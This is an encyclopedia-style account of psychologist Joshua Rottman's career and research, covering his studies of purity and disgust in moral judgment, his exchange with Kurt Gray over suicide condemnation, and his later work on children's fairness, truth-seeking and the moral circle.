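# Joshua Rottman: career and research in developmental moral psychology

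## Doctoral training at Boston University and the studies of purity, 2008–2015

Joshua Rottman is an associate professor of psychology at Franklin & Marshall College in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where he directs the Developing Moral Values Lab. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute, he studies the boundaries of morality, the development of disgust, and children's trust in what others tell them.

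Developmental moral psychology is the study of how people come to hold their moral beliefs. Its older tradition, which runs from Jean Piaget through Lawrence Kohlberg to Elliot Turiel, holds that children reason about consequences. For example, a child sees that hitting makes someone cry and concludes that hitting is wrong. Psychologists test children as well as adults because adults have usually formed their beliefs already. An adult who hears of a strange custom will compare it with familiar ones, whereas a seven-year-old may have to form a belief on the spot. Adults are better suited to other purposes, such as answering long questionnaires that reveal differences between individuals.

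The older account does not easily explain why people condemn some acts that obviously hurt nobody, such as eating a taboo food. Psychologists classify many of these acts under purity, a moral concern with defilement, disgust or the violation of something sacred, as distinct from concern with harm. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt compares the moral mind to taste buds, with inborn receptors for particular kinds of content that culture can adjust only within limits. In a chapter for MIT Press, Rottman and Young thought this a more productive way to explain moral development than focusing on how children reason about their social experience.

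Rottman's later work also depends on the idea of a moral circle, the boundary a person draws between beings that deserve moral concern and things that do not. This boundary depends partly on mind attribution, which means judging that a being can think and act (agency) or feel (experience). Mind attribution also matters to the dispute over purity because Kurt Gray, a psychologist who became Rottman's main critic, holds that moral judgment requires seeing one mind that acts and another that suffers. If Gray is right, anyone who condemns an apparently harmless act must be seeing a victim.

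### Vassar, Boston and the study of purpose

Rottman received a BA in cognitive science from Vassar College in 2008 and joined the Child Cognition Lab at Boston University in 2009, according to *Josh Rottman, MA*, a Boston University profile from the doctoral years. Deborah Kelemen supervised the PhD, and Liane Young of Boston College was co-supervisor. Rottman completed it in 2015 and has worked at Franklin & Marshall since, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' profile, *Assoc. Prof. Joshua Rottman*.

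One early project with Kelemen did not directly concern morality. It examined teleological explanations, which account for a thing by what it is for. Such explanations suit objects like kettles, but physical scientists reject them for natural phenomena such as rain. *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013) reports a study in which physical scientists from top-ranked American universities judged explanations true or false, either at speed or without a time limit. Undergraduates and members of the public of the scientists' own age did the same task. In all three groups, people under time pressure accepted more unwarranted purpose-based explanations. The scientists stayed accurate on control items, which suggests that carelessness did not cause the effect.

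The scientists accepted fewer of these explanations overall, but in a second study they did no better than humanities scholars. This suggests that lengthy education weakens the tendency and that specialising in science has no additional effect. Kelemen, Rottman and their co-author interpret this as evidence of a default that people override but never fully lose. The errors returned under pressure in the experiment, which is consistent with a default but does not show how the tendency arose.

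On the Boston University profile, Rottman named the idea of a "natural order" as a particular interest. This idea connects beliefs about purpose to purity. If people half-believe that natural things exist for a purpose, an act can seem wrong simply because it goes against how things were meant to be.

### Teaching children new wrongs

In *Aliens behaving badly*, Rottman and Kelemen (2012) tried to create new judgments of that kind. They recruited 64 seven-year-olds, mostly from the Boston area, and assigned sixteen to each of four conditions. Every child saw twelve drawings of aliens on a planet called Glinhondo. In six drawings the aliens did something to their own bodies, such as covering their heads with sticks. In the other six they did something to their surroundings, such as filling a forest with cotton balls. None of the actions harmed anyone. After each picture the child chose between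 "wrong" and "OK".

In the disgust condition, the room stank of a joke-shop spray, the child sniffed a box to find out "what Glinhondo smells like", and the experimenter called each act disgusting and gross. In the unnatural condition, children smelled nothing and heard that the aliens were never meant to do this and that it was really unnatural. Each drawing showed only half of the aliens doing the act, so that it did not look like a local custom. A combined condition used the smell, these drawings, the statement about what the aliens were meant to do, and the word "gross". In the control condition, children heard that the acts were boring.

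Children in the combined condition called the acts wrong 65% of the time, compared with 19% in the control condition. Disgust alone and unnaturalness alone each raised condemnation above the control level, but only to about half of responses. The two effects were additive, and neither amplified the other. This is evidence against the strong form of a proposal by the philosopher Shaun Nichols, which holds that moral beliefs take hold only when a norm and a feeling work together. Children condemned acts on the environment more often than acts on the body (54% compared with 34%), regardless of what they had heard.

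So a few sentences from an unfamiliar adult could lead children to judge an innocuous act wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the view that children work out morality from consequences. It is less clear whether the children reacted to the smell or only to an adult saying "gross", because Rottman and Kelemen had deliberately combined the smell with the words to make sure the children felt disgust.

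Rottman's dissertation work tested the effects of smell and testimony separately. In *The Impact of Testimony on Children’s Moralization of Novel Actions*, a 2017 paper adapted from the dissertation, Rottman, Young and Kelemen tested 120 seven-year-olds with the same kind of pictures. One group smelled the spray and heard no evaluation. A second heard that the acts were disgusting, a third heard that they were angering and irritating, and a control group got neither smell nor comment. Compared with the control group, hearing about disgust nearly tripled the odds that children would call an act wrong (an odds ratio of 2.92), and hearing about anger had about the same effect (3.05). The smell alone gave a ratio of 1.86, which was not statistically significant.

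Rottman and colleagues concluded that talk rather than odour had probably produced the 2012 result. This is the likelier explanation, but with thirty children per group, they could not rule out an effect of the bad smell. The confidence interval for the smell, 0.77 to 4.47, includes the estimates for both kinds of talk.

When the experimenter asked why an act was wrong, children who had heard about disgust mentioned it in only about 6% of their explanations. Across all conditions, roughly 65% of explanations cited harm to others, harm to the self, or unfairness and obstruction, none of which the pictures showed. Rottman and colleagues took these as reasons the children supplied after the fact. They also acknowledged that the pattern agrees with Gray's finding that people who condemn an act tend to perceive harm in it.

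In a second study, thirty more children heard testimony that gave the same sorts of reasons, for instance that an act hurt others or was weird and unnecessary. They accepted reasons that fit the act poorly about as readily as reasons that fit it well. About three months later, 28 of them judged the pictures again for a new experimenter, who offered no comment. They condemned fewer acts than before, but part of the new belief had lasted.

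### Suicide and the soul

Suicide is a difficult case for a theory that requires a wrongdoer and a victim, because they are the same person. It does not refute the theory, though, since 71% of respondents in an earlier survey by Peter DeScioli and colleagues thought that suicide wrongs someone, and they usually named the family or the person who died. In *Tainting the soul* (2014), Rottman, Kelemen and Young asked whether perceiving such victims leads people to condemn suicide or only helps them justify the condemnation afterwards.

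The researchers wrote eight obituaries of invented people. In one, Louise Parker died at 68, and her brother remembered her as a terrific sister whose charm was contagious. Half of the participants read that all eight people had died by suicide, and half read that they had died by homicide. The two versions differed only in that word, and neither described how the death came about. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how morally wrong the death was, how much harm it caused, whether it tainted the purity of the person's soul, and how much anger and disgust they felt.

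The researchers recruited 224 adults living in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded people who had rushed, failed an attention check or reported being non-American, which left 174, with 87 in each condition. The sample leaned liberal and non-religious. On average, participants rated suicide 4.90 for wrongness and homicide 6.83. They also rated the suicides as far more harmful than tainting, and judging by the averages alone, suicide would count as a harm violation.

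The paper's argument depends on regression, because averages cannot show what separates readers who condemn suicide from those who do not. Regression estimates how well each rating predicts condemnation while holding the others constant. Rottman and colleagues ran four regressions, each comparing a purity measure with its harm counterpart. The table gives the share of variation in condemnation of suicide that each predictor uniquely accounts for (the square of the semi-partial correlation in the paper).

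| What participants reported | Purity side | Harm side |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the obituaries | Taint to the soul: 37% | Harm: 2% |
| Feelings on reading them | Disgust: 16% | Anger: under 1% |
| General moral concerns, from a separate questionnaire | Purity: 41% | Harm: 0% |
| Lasting disposition | Proneness to disgust: 5% | Proneness to anger: 2% |

Of the purity and harm predictors, only the four purity predictors were statistically significant. In the ratings of homicide, perceived harm predicted the harshest judgments, but taint to the soul did not. The separate questionnaire gave consistent results.

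Conservative and religious participants condemned suicide more, but the purity result held when the researchers controlled for politics and religion. It also held among non-religious liberals alone, many of whom presumably don't believe they have a soul that could be tainted. Participants seemed unaware of what their judgments tracked. When asked directly, they agreed more with the principle that suicide is wrong because it hurts others (5.26 out of 7) than with the principle that it violates the sacredness of the self (3.94). But agreement with the purity principle correlated strongly with condemnation of the suicides in the obituaries (.76), while agreement with the harm principle hardly did (.08).

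Because the question "Did this cause harm?" is vague, a second study had 89 adults rate the same suicides separately for harm to other people, to the self and to God, as well as for taint to the soul. Taint again strongly predicted condemnation. Harm to others (p = .057) and harm to the self (p = .089) fell short of significance, and harm to God had no visible effect. Harm to others did predict condemnation among men, but not among women. In the supplement, Rottman and colleagues report that the purity result again held among non-religious liberals. They also ran four more replications of the basic design.

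The finding on disgust is of some interest because most research on moral disgust uses corpses, sex or bodily contamination, and these obituaries contain none of them. In a comment from the same year, listed on PhilPeople, Rottman and Young called it a theoretical challenge to explain why spiritual defilement or a breach of the "natural order" should disgust anyone, since neither carries a risk of infection.

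The data are correlational, although Boston College announced that people condemn suicide because they believe it taints the soul, and the paper also uses "because". The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that nobody had yet shown purity beliefs to play a causal role, and that all the participants came from the United States. The wording of the key question is also a concern, since someone who agrees that a suicide tainted the person's soul may already be expressing a moral judgment, which would explain why the answer predicts that judgment. Rottman and colleagues' separate questionnaire partly addresses this concern, because it does not mention suicide and gave the same pattern.

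### The exchange with Kurt Gray

Gray's theory was the paper's stated target, and Gray replied within months. In *Harm concerns predict moral judgments of suicide*, Gray (2014) pooled the studies in a meta-analysis and found that harm was a significant predictor. Gray blamed the weak results in single studies on small samples, restrictive exclusion rules, one outlying participant and overreliance on the p < .05 threshold. With revised analyses, the link between harm and condemnation became robust. This is plausible because the original paper's p-values for three harm measures (.089, .057 and .089) look more like a small effect in modest samples than like no effect.

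In *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide*, Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014) defended their decisions about which participants to exclude. Gray had suggested that the fastest participants were the most intuitive and therefore the most likely to perceive harm, but speed did not correlate with harm ratings in the first study (r = .01). The researchers said they kept the outlier, who had passed the attention checks and answered consistently, because they had set their exclusion rules before running the analyses.

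Then they recalculated everything without the speed rule and with statistical outliers removed, as Gray wanted. Across six studies, ratings of taint explained 34.5% of the variance in condemnation, and ratings of harm explained 5.6%. On the general questionnaire, which four of the studies included, taint explained 30.3% and harm 0.0%.

Gray was right that perceived harm plays some part in why people condemn suicide, and the original claim that they think it wrong "not because" of perceived harm was too strong. Rottman and colleagues largely gave up that claim and argued instead that purity concerns matter more than harm. On that point their case is much stronger than Gray's, at least as an explanation of why some Americans condemn suicide more than others.

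This claim is weaker than it sounds. If almost every reader thinks suicide is very harmful, harm cannot explain much of the difference between their judgments, even if it is part of everyone's reason for thinking suicide wrong. Gray's theory is about what moral judgment consists of, not why people disagree, so a regression could split the explained variance 34.5 to 5.6 without refuting it. A small positive coefficient for harm does not establish that harm is the essence of moral judgment, either.

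Gray's lab later offered broader evidence in *Harm mediates the disgust immorality link*, a set of three studies. Perceived harm statistically accounted for much of the connection between disgust and condemnation, even for supposedly harmless acts. In *The theory of dyadic morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) then argued that people do not intuitively see any wrong as harmless. But the mediation evidence is again correlational. Someone who already thinks an act is wrong may look for harm in it, as the children in Boston appear to have done.

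Experiments that change the facts of the case provide stronger evidence. In *What drives opposition to suicide*, Landy and Shah tested ten explanations, and seven of their manipulations shifted people's judgments. Two of these varied how long the person had left to live and whether the person had close relationships, which both affect how much anyone loses by the death. Others, such as the person's moral and religious background, fit a harm account less easily. Participants still judged suicide wrong in every case. Rottman later compared impurity and harm again at Franklin & Marshall, in a test that varied the amount of each.

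### From purity to conservation

The last paper of the Boston years, *Hindering Harm and Preserving Purity* (Rottman, Kelemen and Young, 2015), was a review that considered whether campaigners could persuade people to see climate change as a moral issue by appealing to the same two concerns, harm and purity. Climate change does not easily provoke moral intuitions, because it is abstract and distant, and people cause it mostly by omission and without meaning to.

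Appeals to harm require a victim, such as future generations or the poor, but many people do not extend moral concern to animals and plants because they do not think these have the right kind of mind. Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human mental capacities to something that is not human, can increase this concern. People who think of animals as humanlike report moral concern for more species, and adults who personify nature feel closer to it and do more to conserve it. But in one experiment, people who watched chimpanzees dressed up as entertainers gave less to wildlife charities than people who watched a film about wild chimpanzees. Seeing an animal as humanlike can also reduce concern for it if the animal competes with people for land.

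Moral concerns about purity do not require an individual victim, so they fit damage to whole ecosystems. They also depend less on intent, since people judge accidental defilement almost as harshly as deliberate defilement. Rottman and colleagues' best direct evidence was a 2013 study by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. In it, a message about cleansing a contaminated environment made the attitudes of American conservatives, but not liberals, more pro-environmental. A message about harm changed neither group's attitudes. Rottman and colleagues also cited the alien experiment, in which children had most readily condemned acts affecting the environment, but noted that psychologists disputed whether disgust can cause moral judgments. Their own 2017 results soon gave reason to base that part of the argument more on talk about disgust and less on the feeling itself.

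They acknowledged that the idea has limits. People who care more about purity in general tend to oppose measures against climate change, even after researchers control for political conservatism. Making people more purity-minded would therefore not help; campaigners have to present nature itself as the thing that pollution defiles. Religious language can support either guarding creation or a God-given right to exploit it. Even people who grant some moral worth to animals and landscapes usually rank them well below humans, though Rottman found exceptions when he later measured the trade-offs that individuals make between nature and other people.

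## Franklin & Marshall College and the Developing Moral Values Lab, from 2015

Rottman is currently an associate professor of psychology and of Scientific and Philosophical Studies of Mind, and chairs the psychology department, according to Franklin & Marshall College's *Josh D Rottman*. Scientific and Philosophical Studies of Mind is a program that combines philosophy, psychology and other subjects, and offers majors in cognitive science and moral psychology. Cognitive science students ask how minds fit into the natural world and whether animals, computers or robots can think. One question in moral psychology, according to the college's *About Moral Psychology*, is whether the moral sense is innate or learned. Rottman's course on the origins of moral thought covers human evolution, modern history and individual development.

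Rottman spent a first sabbatical as an academic visitor at the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Penn State's page *Joshua Rottman* lists an external affiliation with the university's moral consortium. Neither institution gives dates.

The Developing Moral Values Lab studies adults and children between the ages of 5 and 10. It lists five current questions:

- which beings people think deserve moral consideration, and why children and adults differ about this
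- how knowing that one could be wrong affects whom one trusts
- whether people think it good to change one's mind when the evidence is strong
- what makes someone count as a good person, and what happens after a lapse
- why some people care deeply about the planet while others think humans may exploit nature

Undergraduates run much of this research with Rottman and often become co-authors. The lab's 2026 paper on truth-seeking had eleven authors, six of whom were undergraduates. Students also pursue their own projects, two of which led to the later studies of robots.

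Rottman continued to collaborate with his doctoral supervisors. Young worked on the studies of dosage and fairness, and Kelemen and Peter Blake of Boston University also worked on fairness. Angie Johnston of Boston College worked on attitudes to dirty people, J. M. DeJesus on disgust at uncontaminated food, and C. J. M. White and Mark Schaller on how people respond to wrongdoing by adults and by children. Jonathan Lane of Vanderbilt, Emlen Metz of Berkeley, Paul Harris of Harvard and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong of Duke worked on the truth-seeking paper.

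### Whether the amount matters

Rottman and Gray had argued over correlations from the suicide studies. In *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm* (2019), Rottman and Young instead ran an experiment that varied how much of a wrong someone did.

Suppose someone throws a rock at a farm animal. A large rock seems worse than a small one because it does more damage. Now suppose someone eats flesh from a corpse. If people judge this act by its size too, a large helping should seem worse than a small one by a similar margin. But if they object to the person doing it at all, the first bite accounts for nearly all of the wrong. If the amount affects judgments of harm much more than judgments of impurity, people are judging the two somewhat differently.

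Rottman and Young called this last prediction the mere-trace hypothesis. It fits older research on contamination, in which people disliked the idea of wearing an unsavoury person's sweater even after a thorough wash. Rottman and Young tested it against two rival hypotheses. The first was that the amount matters equally for every kind of wrong. The second was that people care more about outcomes when they judge impure acts, to compensate for the finding that they care less about intentions.

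The researchers paired harmful acts with impure ones and described the quantities in the same words. For example, they paired punching one or twenty people with inappropriately touching one or twenty corpses. American adults rated each act's wrongness from 0 to 100. The third study used new acts and very small quantities, such as a single drop or a teaspoon, and the researchers registered its design and analysis in advance. The table shows how many points the larger amount added to the average rating.

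| Study | Adults | Harmful acts | Impure acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 81 | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 168 | 9.4 | 4.4 |

The difference between harm and impurity was statistically significant every time. The two sets of acts got similar ratings overall, so one set was probably not simply more serious than the other. The results count against both rival accounts, but the amount still had a small, significant effect on judgments of impurity, so Rottman and Young allowed that the two kinds of judgment might differ only in degree.

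It is less clear whether impurity itself causes the difference. In the second study, the amount of an act mattered less when participants thought the act was more impure (r = −.69), but this correlation was based on sixteen acts and nearly vanished in the third study (r = −.12). Gray and a colleague had argued that the impure acts in such experiments are often just weirder than the harmful ones. Rottman and Young matched their acts for severity but not for weirdness, because they consider unnaturalness part of what makes an act impure. Their experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of impurity and weirdness. *Dissociation Between Impurity and Harm* (2021) still listed both weirdness and sensitivity to amount among the disputed differences between impurity and harm.

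Describing the amounts in the same words also does not guarantee that the increases are equivalent. Drawing a teaspoon of a colleague's blood instead of a drop means a deeper wound, whereas a teaspoon of sterile urine in someone's drink does no more physical damage than a drop. Gray could reply that this explains the result, because people are tracking harm in both cases and it grows faster in one. Participants did see harm in the impure acts, rating their harmfulness 55 out of 100 in the second study and 43 in the third. So the experiment is good evidence that people weigh amounts differently for the two lists of acts, but weaker evidence that they have a separate faculty for judging purity.

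### Dirty people and disgusting groups

Rottman and Young compared their result to the American "one-drop rule", under which a single distant African ancestor cancelled a person's supposed racial purity. Other studies from the lab looked directly at how disgust affects the way people treat each other.

For their 2020 paper, Rottman, Johnston and four undergraduates ran three experiments with about 260 children and adults in the United States and India, according to Boston College's announcement, *In sickness and in filth*. The Swaddle's *Children as young as five exhibit bias against people who appear unclean* reported that, from the age of five, participants were less likely to trust information from people who looked unclean and less likely to think them intelligent or kind. The bias was stronger when participants judged people of about their own age.

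Rottman told Medical Xpress (*New study finds biases against physically dirty people*, 2020) that there were no clear differences between attitudes to people who were sick, dirty by accident or dirty on purpose. This suggests that participants were not just reasonably inferring that someone who chooses to stay filthy may be careless in other ways. It also resembles the finding that intentions matter little in judgments of impurity. However, the experiments could easily have missed a modest difference, because they had so few participants spread over several ages and two countries.

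In *Disgusting Democrats and Repulsive Republicans*, Landy, Rottman and colleagues (2021) reported three preregistered studies, with 915 participants in total, of how adults express disgust toward political opponents. Participants called members of the other party "disgusting", but the effect was generally weaker on more concrete self-report questions and absent on a nonverbal measure. Some of what people call disgust at their opponents may therefore be a strong way of expressing dislike, although Landy and colleagues thought that social groups could provoke genuine physical disgust.

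Propagandists have long described immigrants as dirty, and by 2020 Rottman's team was studying whether such labels affect children. In 2022, Rottman and Anastasiia Grigoreva, one of the undergraduates on the dirty-people paper, published *Does disgust-eliciting propaganda shape children's attitudes toward novel immigrant groups?* in *Acta Psychologica* (Neurotree, *Joshua Rottman*). Children cannot already have heard anything about unfamiliar groups, which was also the advantage of using aliens in Boston.

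Experiments by other researchers suggest that disgust at a person can affect moral judgments of their unrelated conduct. In *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024), participants judged adults who seemed disgusting more harshly, even for wrongs that had nothing to do with purity, and praised them less for good deeds.

### Changing children's idea of fairness

The alien experiments had shown that an adult's words could give children a moral view where they had none. Fair sharing is a harder test of what adults can teach, because most six-year-olds already have a view about it. Younger children tend to favour equal shares, and as they grow older they increasingly give more to whoever did more work. The tradition that began with Piaget attributed this shift to maturing reasoning, but that cannot be the whole explanation if a few sentences can reverse a child's preference.

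In *The moral, or the story?*, Rottman, Zizik and colleagues (2020) told each child about two other children, one of whom had finished three-quarters of a task and the other a quarter. The child divided eight stickers or temporary tattoos between the two. Children who had shared equally then heard a case for merit, and those who had rewarded merit heard a case for equality. Afterwards, a second experimenter, whom the child had not met, gave the child a similar task. The child got none of the prizes, so selfishness could not affect the result.

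The researchers read 32 children a book of facts about beavers to estimate how many would switch for no particular reason. Seven (22%) switched.

The first messages were illustrated stories in which beavers decide to divide their wood in a new way. Of 70 children, 23% switched, about the same as after the book of facts. The children understood the story, and 77% endorsed its lesson for beavers, but they did not apply it to the stickers.

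In the second study, the experimenter used a 59-word message to tell 101 children that the other way of sharing these same prizes was much better. This time 67% switched. It made no significant difference whether the experimenter appealed to the recipients' feelings or to a principle, such as that each child should get what they had earned.

The beaver story was less like the task than the experimenter's remarks were, which may be why children learned from the remarks and not from the story. A third study therefore used the same plot for both formats, in which an art teacher changes her mind about how to divide prizes among her pupils. Children either heard this as a picture book or watched the teacher tell it on video. The two formats worked about equally well. Of 77 children, 47% switched straight away, and 59% of the 68 who came back about three weeks later divided the prizes by the new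 principle.

Messages in favour of equality had a more reliable effect than those in favour of merit. In both formats they moved 62.5% of children immediately. The merit story moved 32% and the merit video 40%, neither significantly more than the 22% baseline. Rottman and colleagues suggested that children return easily to a principle they held when younger. The effect of the merit messages grew over the following weeks, perhaps because children needed time to absorb them.

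The evidence for immediate change after direct instruction is strong. Some of that change may be obedience, although the second experimenter was there to reduce it. The evidence for lasting change is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured the baseline within a single session, and children might switch more often over three weeks regardless of what they heard. The baseline also comes from only 32 children, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. The 67% in the second study is well above that range, but the 45% for the merit story after three weeks is only slightly above it.

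### Truth-seeking and loyalty

In the fairness studies, children changed their minds because an adult told them to. *Children and adults think truth-seeking should prevail over partisanship* (Rottman, Favilla and colleagues, 2026) instead examined how people judge someone who changes their mind because of evidence, when this means breaking with their own group. The two preregistered studies had 632 American participants in total, including children aged 6 to 9.

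Adults in the first study read stories about real political disputes, such as whether college should be free or whether corporations should pay a carbon tax. In each story, a Democrat or a Republican holds their party's view and then encounters good evidence that the other party is right. Participants rated how good or bad it would be for this person to want to learn more, adopt the other party's belief, or keep their own. They also said what the person should tell a fellow party member who asked which belief was correct. Some participants imagined themselves in the person's place.

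In the second study, children and adults answered similar questions about fictional groups with made-up beliefs, in which nobody had a stake. Both age groups approved of seeking information, changing one's mind, and telling others that the rival group was right. Adults in the first study also approved, but less strongly.

Real and fictional disputes appeared in separate studies, so other differences between the studies could have contributed to that gap. And since children judged only fictional groups, the finding that six-year-olds prefer truth to loyalty says nothing about groups they care about. A survey that the researchers ran before the first study allows a cleaner comparison. In it, 440 adults read nearly the same political stories, and the character belonged either to their own party or to the other one. In the supplement, Rottman and colleagues report these shares:

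| Participants' judgment | Character from the other party | Character from own party |
|---|---|---|
| Good to want more information (when judging someone else) | 95% | 88% |
| Good to adopt the rival belief | 73% | 50% |
| Bad to keep the old belief | 66% | 38% |
| Should tell others the rival belief is right | 63% | 44% |

A Democrat who read about a Republican was approving of the character adopting the Democratic view. When the character had to leave the participant's own side, only half of the ratings favoured the change, even though the evidence in the story supported it.

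The researchers then gave another 196 adults stories in which the evidence was inconclusive. About 90% of ratings still favoured learning more. Many participants now gave neutral answers to the other questions, but those who took a position tended to favour their party. In about 48% of ratings, participants judged it good for an opponent to switch sides, even though no evidence showed that the opponent was wrong. In about half, they judged it good for a member of their own party not to switch.

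People can approve of truth-seeking in a story without risking anything themselves, but a person who changes sides in real life may lose friends or standing. That person also first has to recognise that the evidence is good. The main stories removed this difficulty by stating what the evidence showed. Partisans usually have to judge the evidence for themselves, and a person could sincerely believe that everyone should follow it while always concluding that it supports their own party.

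Rottman and colleagues looked for a connection between what participants praised and how they behaved. In the second study, they asked participants four questions about whether they would believe a knowledgeable person or a popular one when the two disagreed. They also asked participants whether they were intellectually humble, and had parents rate their children's humility. None of these measures reliably predicted approval of truth-seeking. This is weak evidence either way, because answers to the four trust questions were barely consistent with one another. In the earlier survey, adults who described themselves as open-minded approved more of truth-seeking, but that finding also relies on self-description.

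The researchers concluded that people's partisan beliefs may often conflict with the standards they endorse on reflection. An experiment by another team, which Maryland Today (2026) reported in July, gives one reason this might happen. Children stopped favouring their own group's claims about what some images showed when they could answer in private, and they were more accurate when rewarded for correct answers. Evidently, at least some of them could see the truth and had been going along with their group because others would hear their answers.

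## Studies of which beings people think deserve moral concern, 2021–2025

Psychologists usually measure moral expansiveness, or how far a person's moral circle reaches, with a single total. Charlie Crimston and colleagues introduced a questionnaire for this, the Moral Expansiveness Scale, in *Moral Expansiveness*, a set of six studies from 2016. Participants considered 30 entities in ten categories, including relatives, refugees, terrorists, chimpanzees, bees and coral reefs, according to a summary, also titled *Moral Expansiveness*, by the animal advocacy group Faunalytics. None of the categories covered robots or AI. The more total concern a person gives the entities, the larger their moral circle appears.

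A total score doesn't show which beings a person is most concerned about. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each give four beings between 0 points (no concern) and 3 points (the most). Ana gives a forest and a dolphin 3 points each, and a refugee and a homeless person 1 point each. Ben gives the two people 3 points each, and the forest and the dolphin 1 point each. Both total 8, so their moral circles look equally large. But if their town could fund only a nature reserve or a homeless shelter, Ana would probably vote for the reserve and Ben for the shelter.

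### Tree-huggers and human-lovers

Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos (2021), in *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers*, therefore compared the two kinds of concern within each person. They used "tree-huggers" for people who think animals and ecosystems deserve more moral concern than members of marginalized or stigmatized groups do. "Human-lovers" do the reverse. Across three studies with 985 participants, they found that:

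- over a third of participants valued nature over outgroups
- tree-huggers and human-lovers gave the same total amount of moral concern
- compared with human-lovers, tree-huggers attributed more mental capacities to animals and fewer to members of outgroups

A third is a surprisingly large share, given that people usually rank animals and landscapes well below humans. However, the share depends on which animals and which humans the researchers ask about. In the 2016 studies, according to Faunalytics, participants on average gave villains such as terrorists less concern than plants. They also gave more concern to chimpanzees, dolphins and cows than to chickens, fish and bees. Researchers would presumably count more people as tree-huggers if they asked about more animals like dolphins and fewer like bees. The share also does not measure how strongly these people preferred nature.

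The 2021 samples were American, but a much larger project found a similar pattern elsewhere. In *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (2025), Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, including Rottman as last author, reanalysed multinational surveys of 7,443 students and nationally representative surveys of 640,178 people. At least 25% of participants valued nature over humans, and about 35% valued humans over nature. Preferring nature was more common in countries with higher human development and better environmental performance. But national characteristics explained only 5% to 7% of the variance in moral worth, so they poorly predict an individual resident's views. Other researchers had designed most of these surveys for other purposes, which makes the percentages less directly comparable with the 2021 figure. Still, the result seems unlikely to be due to something unusual about the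 American samples.

The difference in mind attribution partly follows from how the researchers formed the groups. Rottman and colleagues expected people to give more moral worth to beings in which they see more of a mind. If so, grouping people by whether they value animals over outgroups will also tend to group them by whose minds they recognise. But a general readiness to see minds cannot fully explain the finding, because the same people attributed relatively more mind to animals and relatively less to some humans.

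It also complicates the advice in the 2015 conservation paper, where Rottman and colleagues discussed anthropomorphism as a way to increase concern for nature. Making animals seem more human might make some humans seem less so. The 2021 data do not establish this, because they come from comparing different people, not from tracking changes in how one person sees animals.

Personality may partly explain why some people lean toward nature and others toward humans. In *HEXACO personality dimensions as predictors of environmental attitudes*, Drosinou, Palomäki and colleagues (2025) asked 634 adults to show how connected they felt to other people and to nature by choosing between pictures of overlapping circles. Extraversion best predicted feeling connected to people, and openness to experience best predicted feeling connected to nature. But someone can feel close to nature without thinking that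 a forest deserves much moral concern, so these results are only weak evidence about the tree-huggers.

### Whether people have a fixed budget of concern

Rottman and colleagues had predicted the equal totals. They reasoned that people often treat moral concern as zero-sum, so one being can gain concern only if another loses it. If everyone had the same fixed amount of concern, tree-huggers and human-lovers would distribute it differently but have the same total.

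The totals did match, but this is weak evidence for a budget. Here are four more invented people, with their concern for nature and for outgroups scored out of 10:

| Invented person | Nature | Outgroups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tree-hugger | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Second tree-hugger | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| First human-lover | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Second human-lover | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Both groups average 11, but the four people differ in their total moral concern, and those who care more about nature generally care more about outgroups too (the correlation is .72).

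This result does not depend on the particular numbers chosen. Researchers sort people by their concern for nature (N) minus their concern for outgroups (O), then compare them on the sum, N + O. Across people, the covariance of N − O and N + O equals the variance of N minus the variance of O. If the two kinds of concern vary about equally, this covariance is close to zero, whether N and O rise together, move in opposite directions or are unrelated. Researchers should therefore expect roughly equal totals whether or not people have a budget of moral concern.

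The equal totals are better evidence against another idea, that people who care about nature have unusually large moral circles. Many tree-huggers evidently do not extend concern in the order this idea assumes, which is first to their families, then to all of humanity, and only then to animals and forests.

A better test for a budget is whether people who value nature more value humans less. Law and colleagues found no consistent evidence that they do. Drosinou and colleagues describe even the 2021 paper as showing that the two kinds of concern are positively related, though a positive relationship is compatible with equal totals, as the table shows. Law and colleagues did find somewhat more outgroup bias among people who valued nature over humans, but people can fall into that category by giving outgroups low ratings.

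These results are evidence against a limit on moral concern that is the same for everyone, but each person could still have their own limit. In the table, the people with totals of 16 and the people with totals of 6 could all be giving as much concern as they can. Comparing different people at one moment cannot show whether such individual limits exist. A better test would be to increase people's concern for animals, for example, and then measure whether the same people become less concerned about refugees.

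Rottman summarised the tree-hugger paper for the Psychology Today blog Moral Boundaries. He also discussed the subject in 2021 on the podcast Philosophical Disquisitions, in an episode called *The Psychology of the Moral Circle*. Its topics included whether the circle can expand indefinitely, whether people have a limited budget of moral concern, and whether most people underuse it. If most people are well below their limit, they could come to care more about forests and refugees at the same time, and researchers would see no trade-off even though a limit exists. This would make the budget idea hard to test with questionnaires, where people can rate one being higher without rating another lower. People do have to make trade-offs when they divide money or time, but this does not show that their concern is limited.

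### Dehumanization or dislike

The title of the 2021 paper refers to dehumanization, and in the same year other psychologists argued that common measures of it do not work. In *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*, Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021) pointed out that researchers often ask whether a group is civil, rational or warm. People regard these traits as typically human, but the traits are also desirable, so someone who gives immigrants a low rating may think of them as less than fully human or may simply dislike them.

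To separate the two, Enock and colleagues needed human traits that nobody would want. They had 30 people rate sixty traits for how far they applied to humans compared with other species, and "corrupt" and "cultured" both ranked near the top. Shortly before the December 2019 election, they asked 130 British residents how typical ten flattering and ten unflattering human traits were of Brexit supporters and of people who wanted to remain in the European Union. Participants thought the flattering traits more typical of their own side and the unflattering ones more typical of the other, and the overall ratings of the two sides did not differ significantly. If participants had dehumanized their opponents, they should have given them lower ratings on both lists. Experiments on attitudes to immigrants and criminals also found that participants attributed the good traits to their own group and the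 bad ones to the outgroup.

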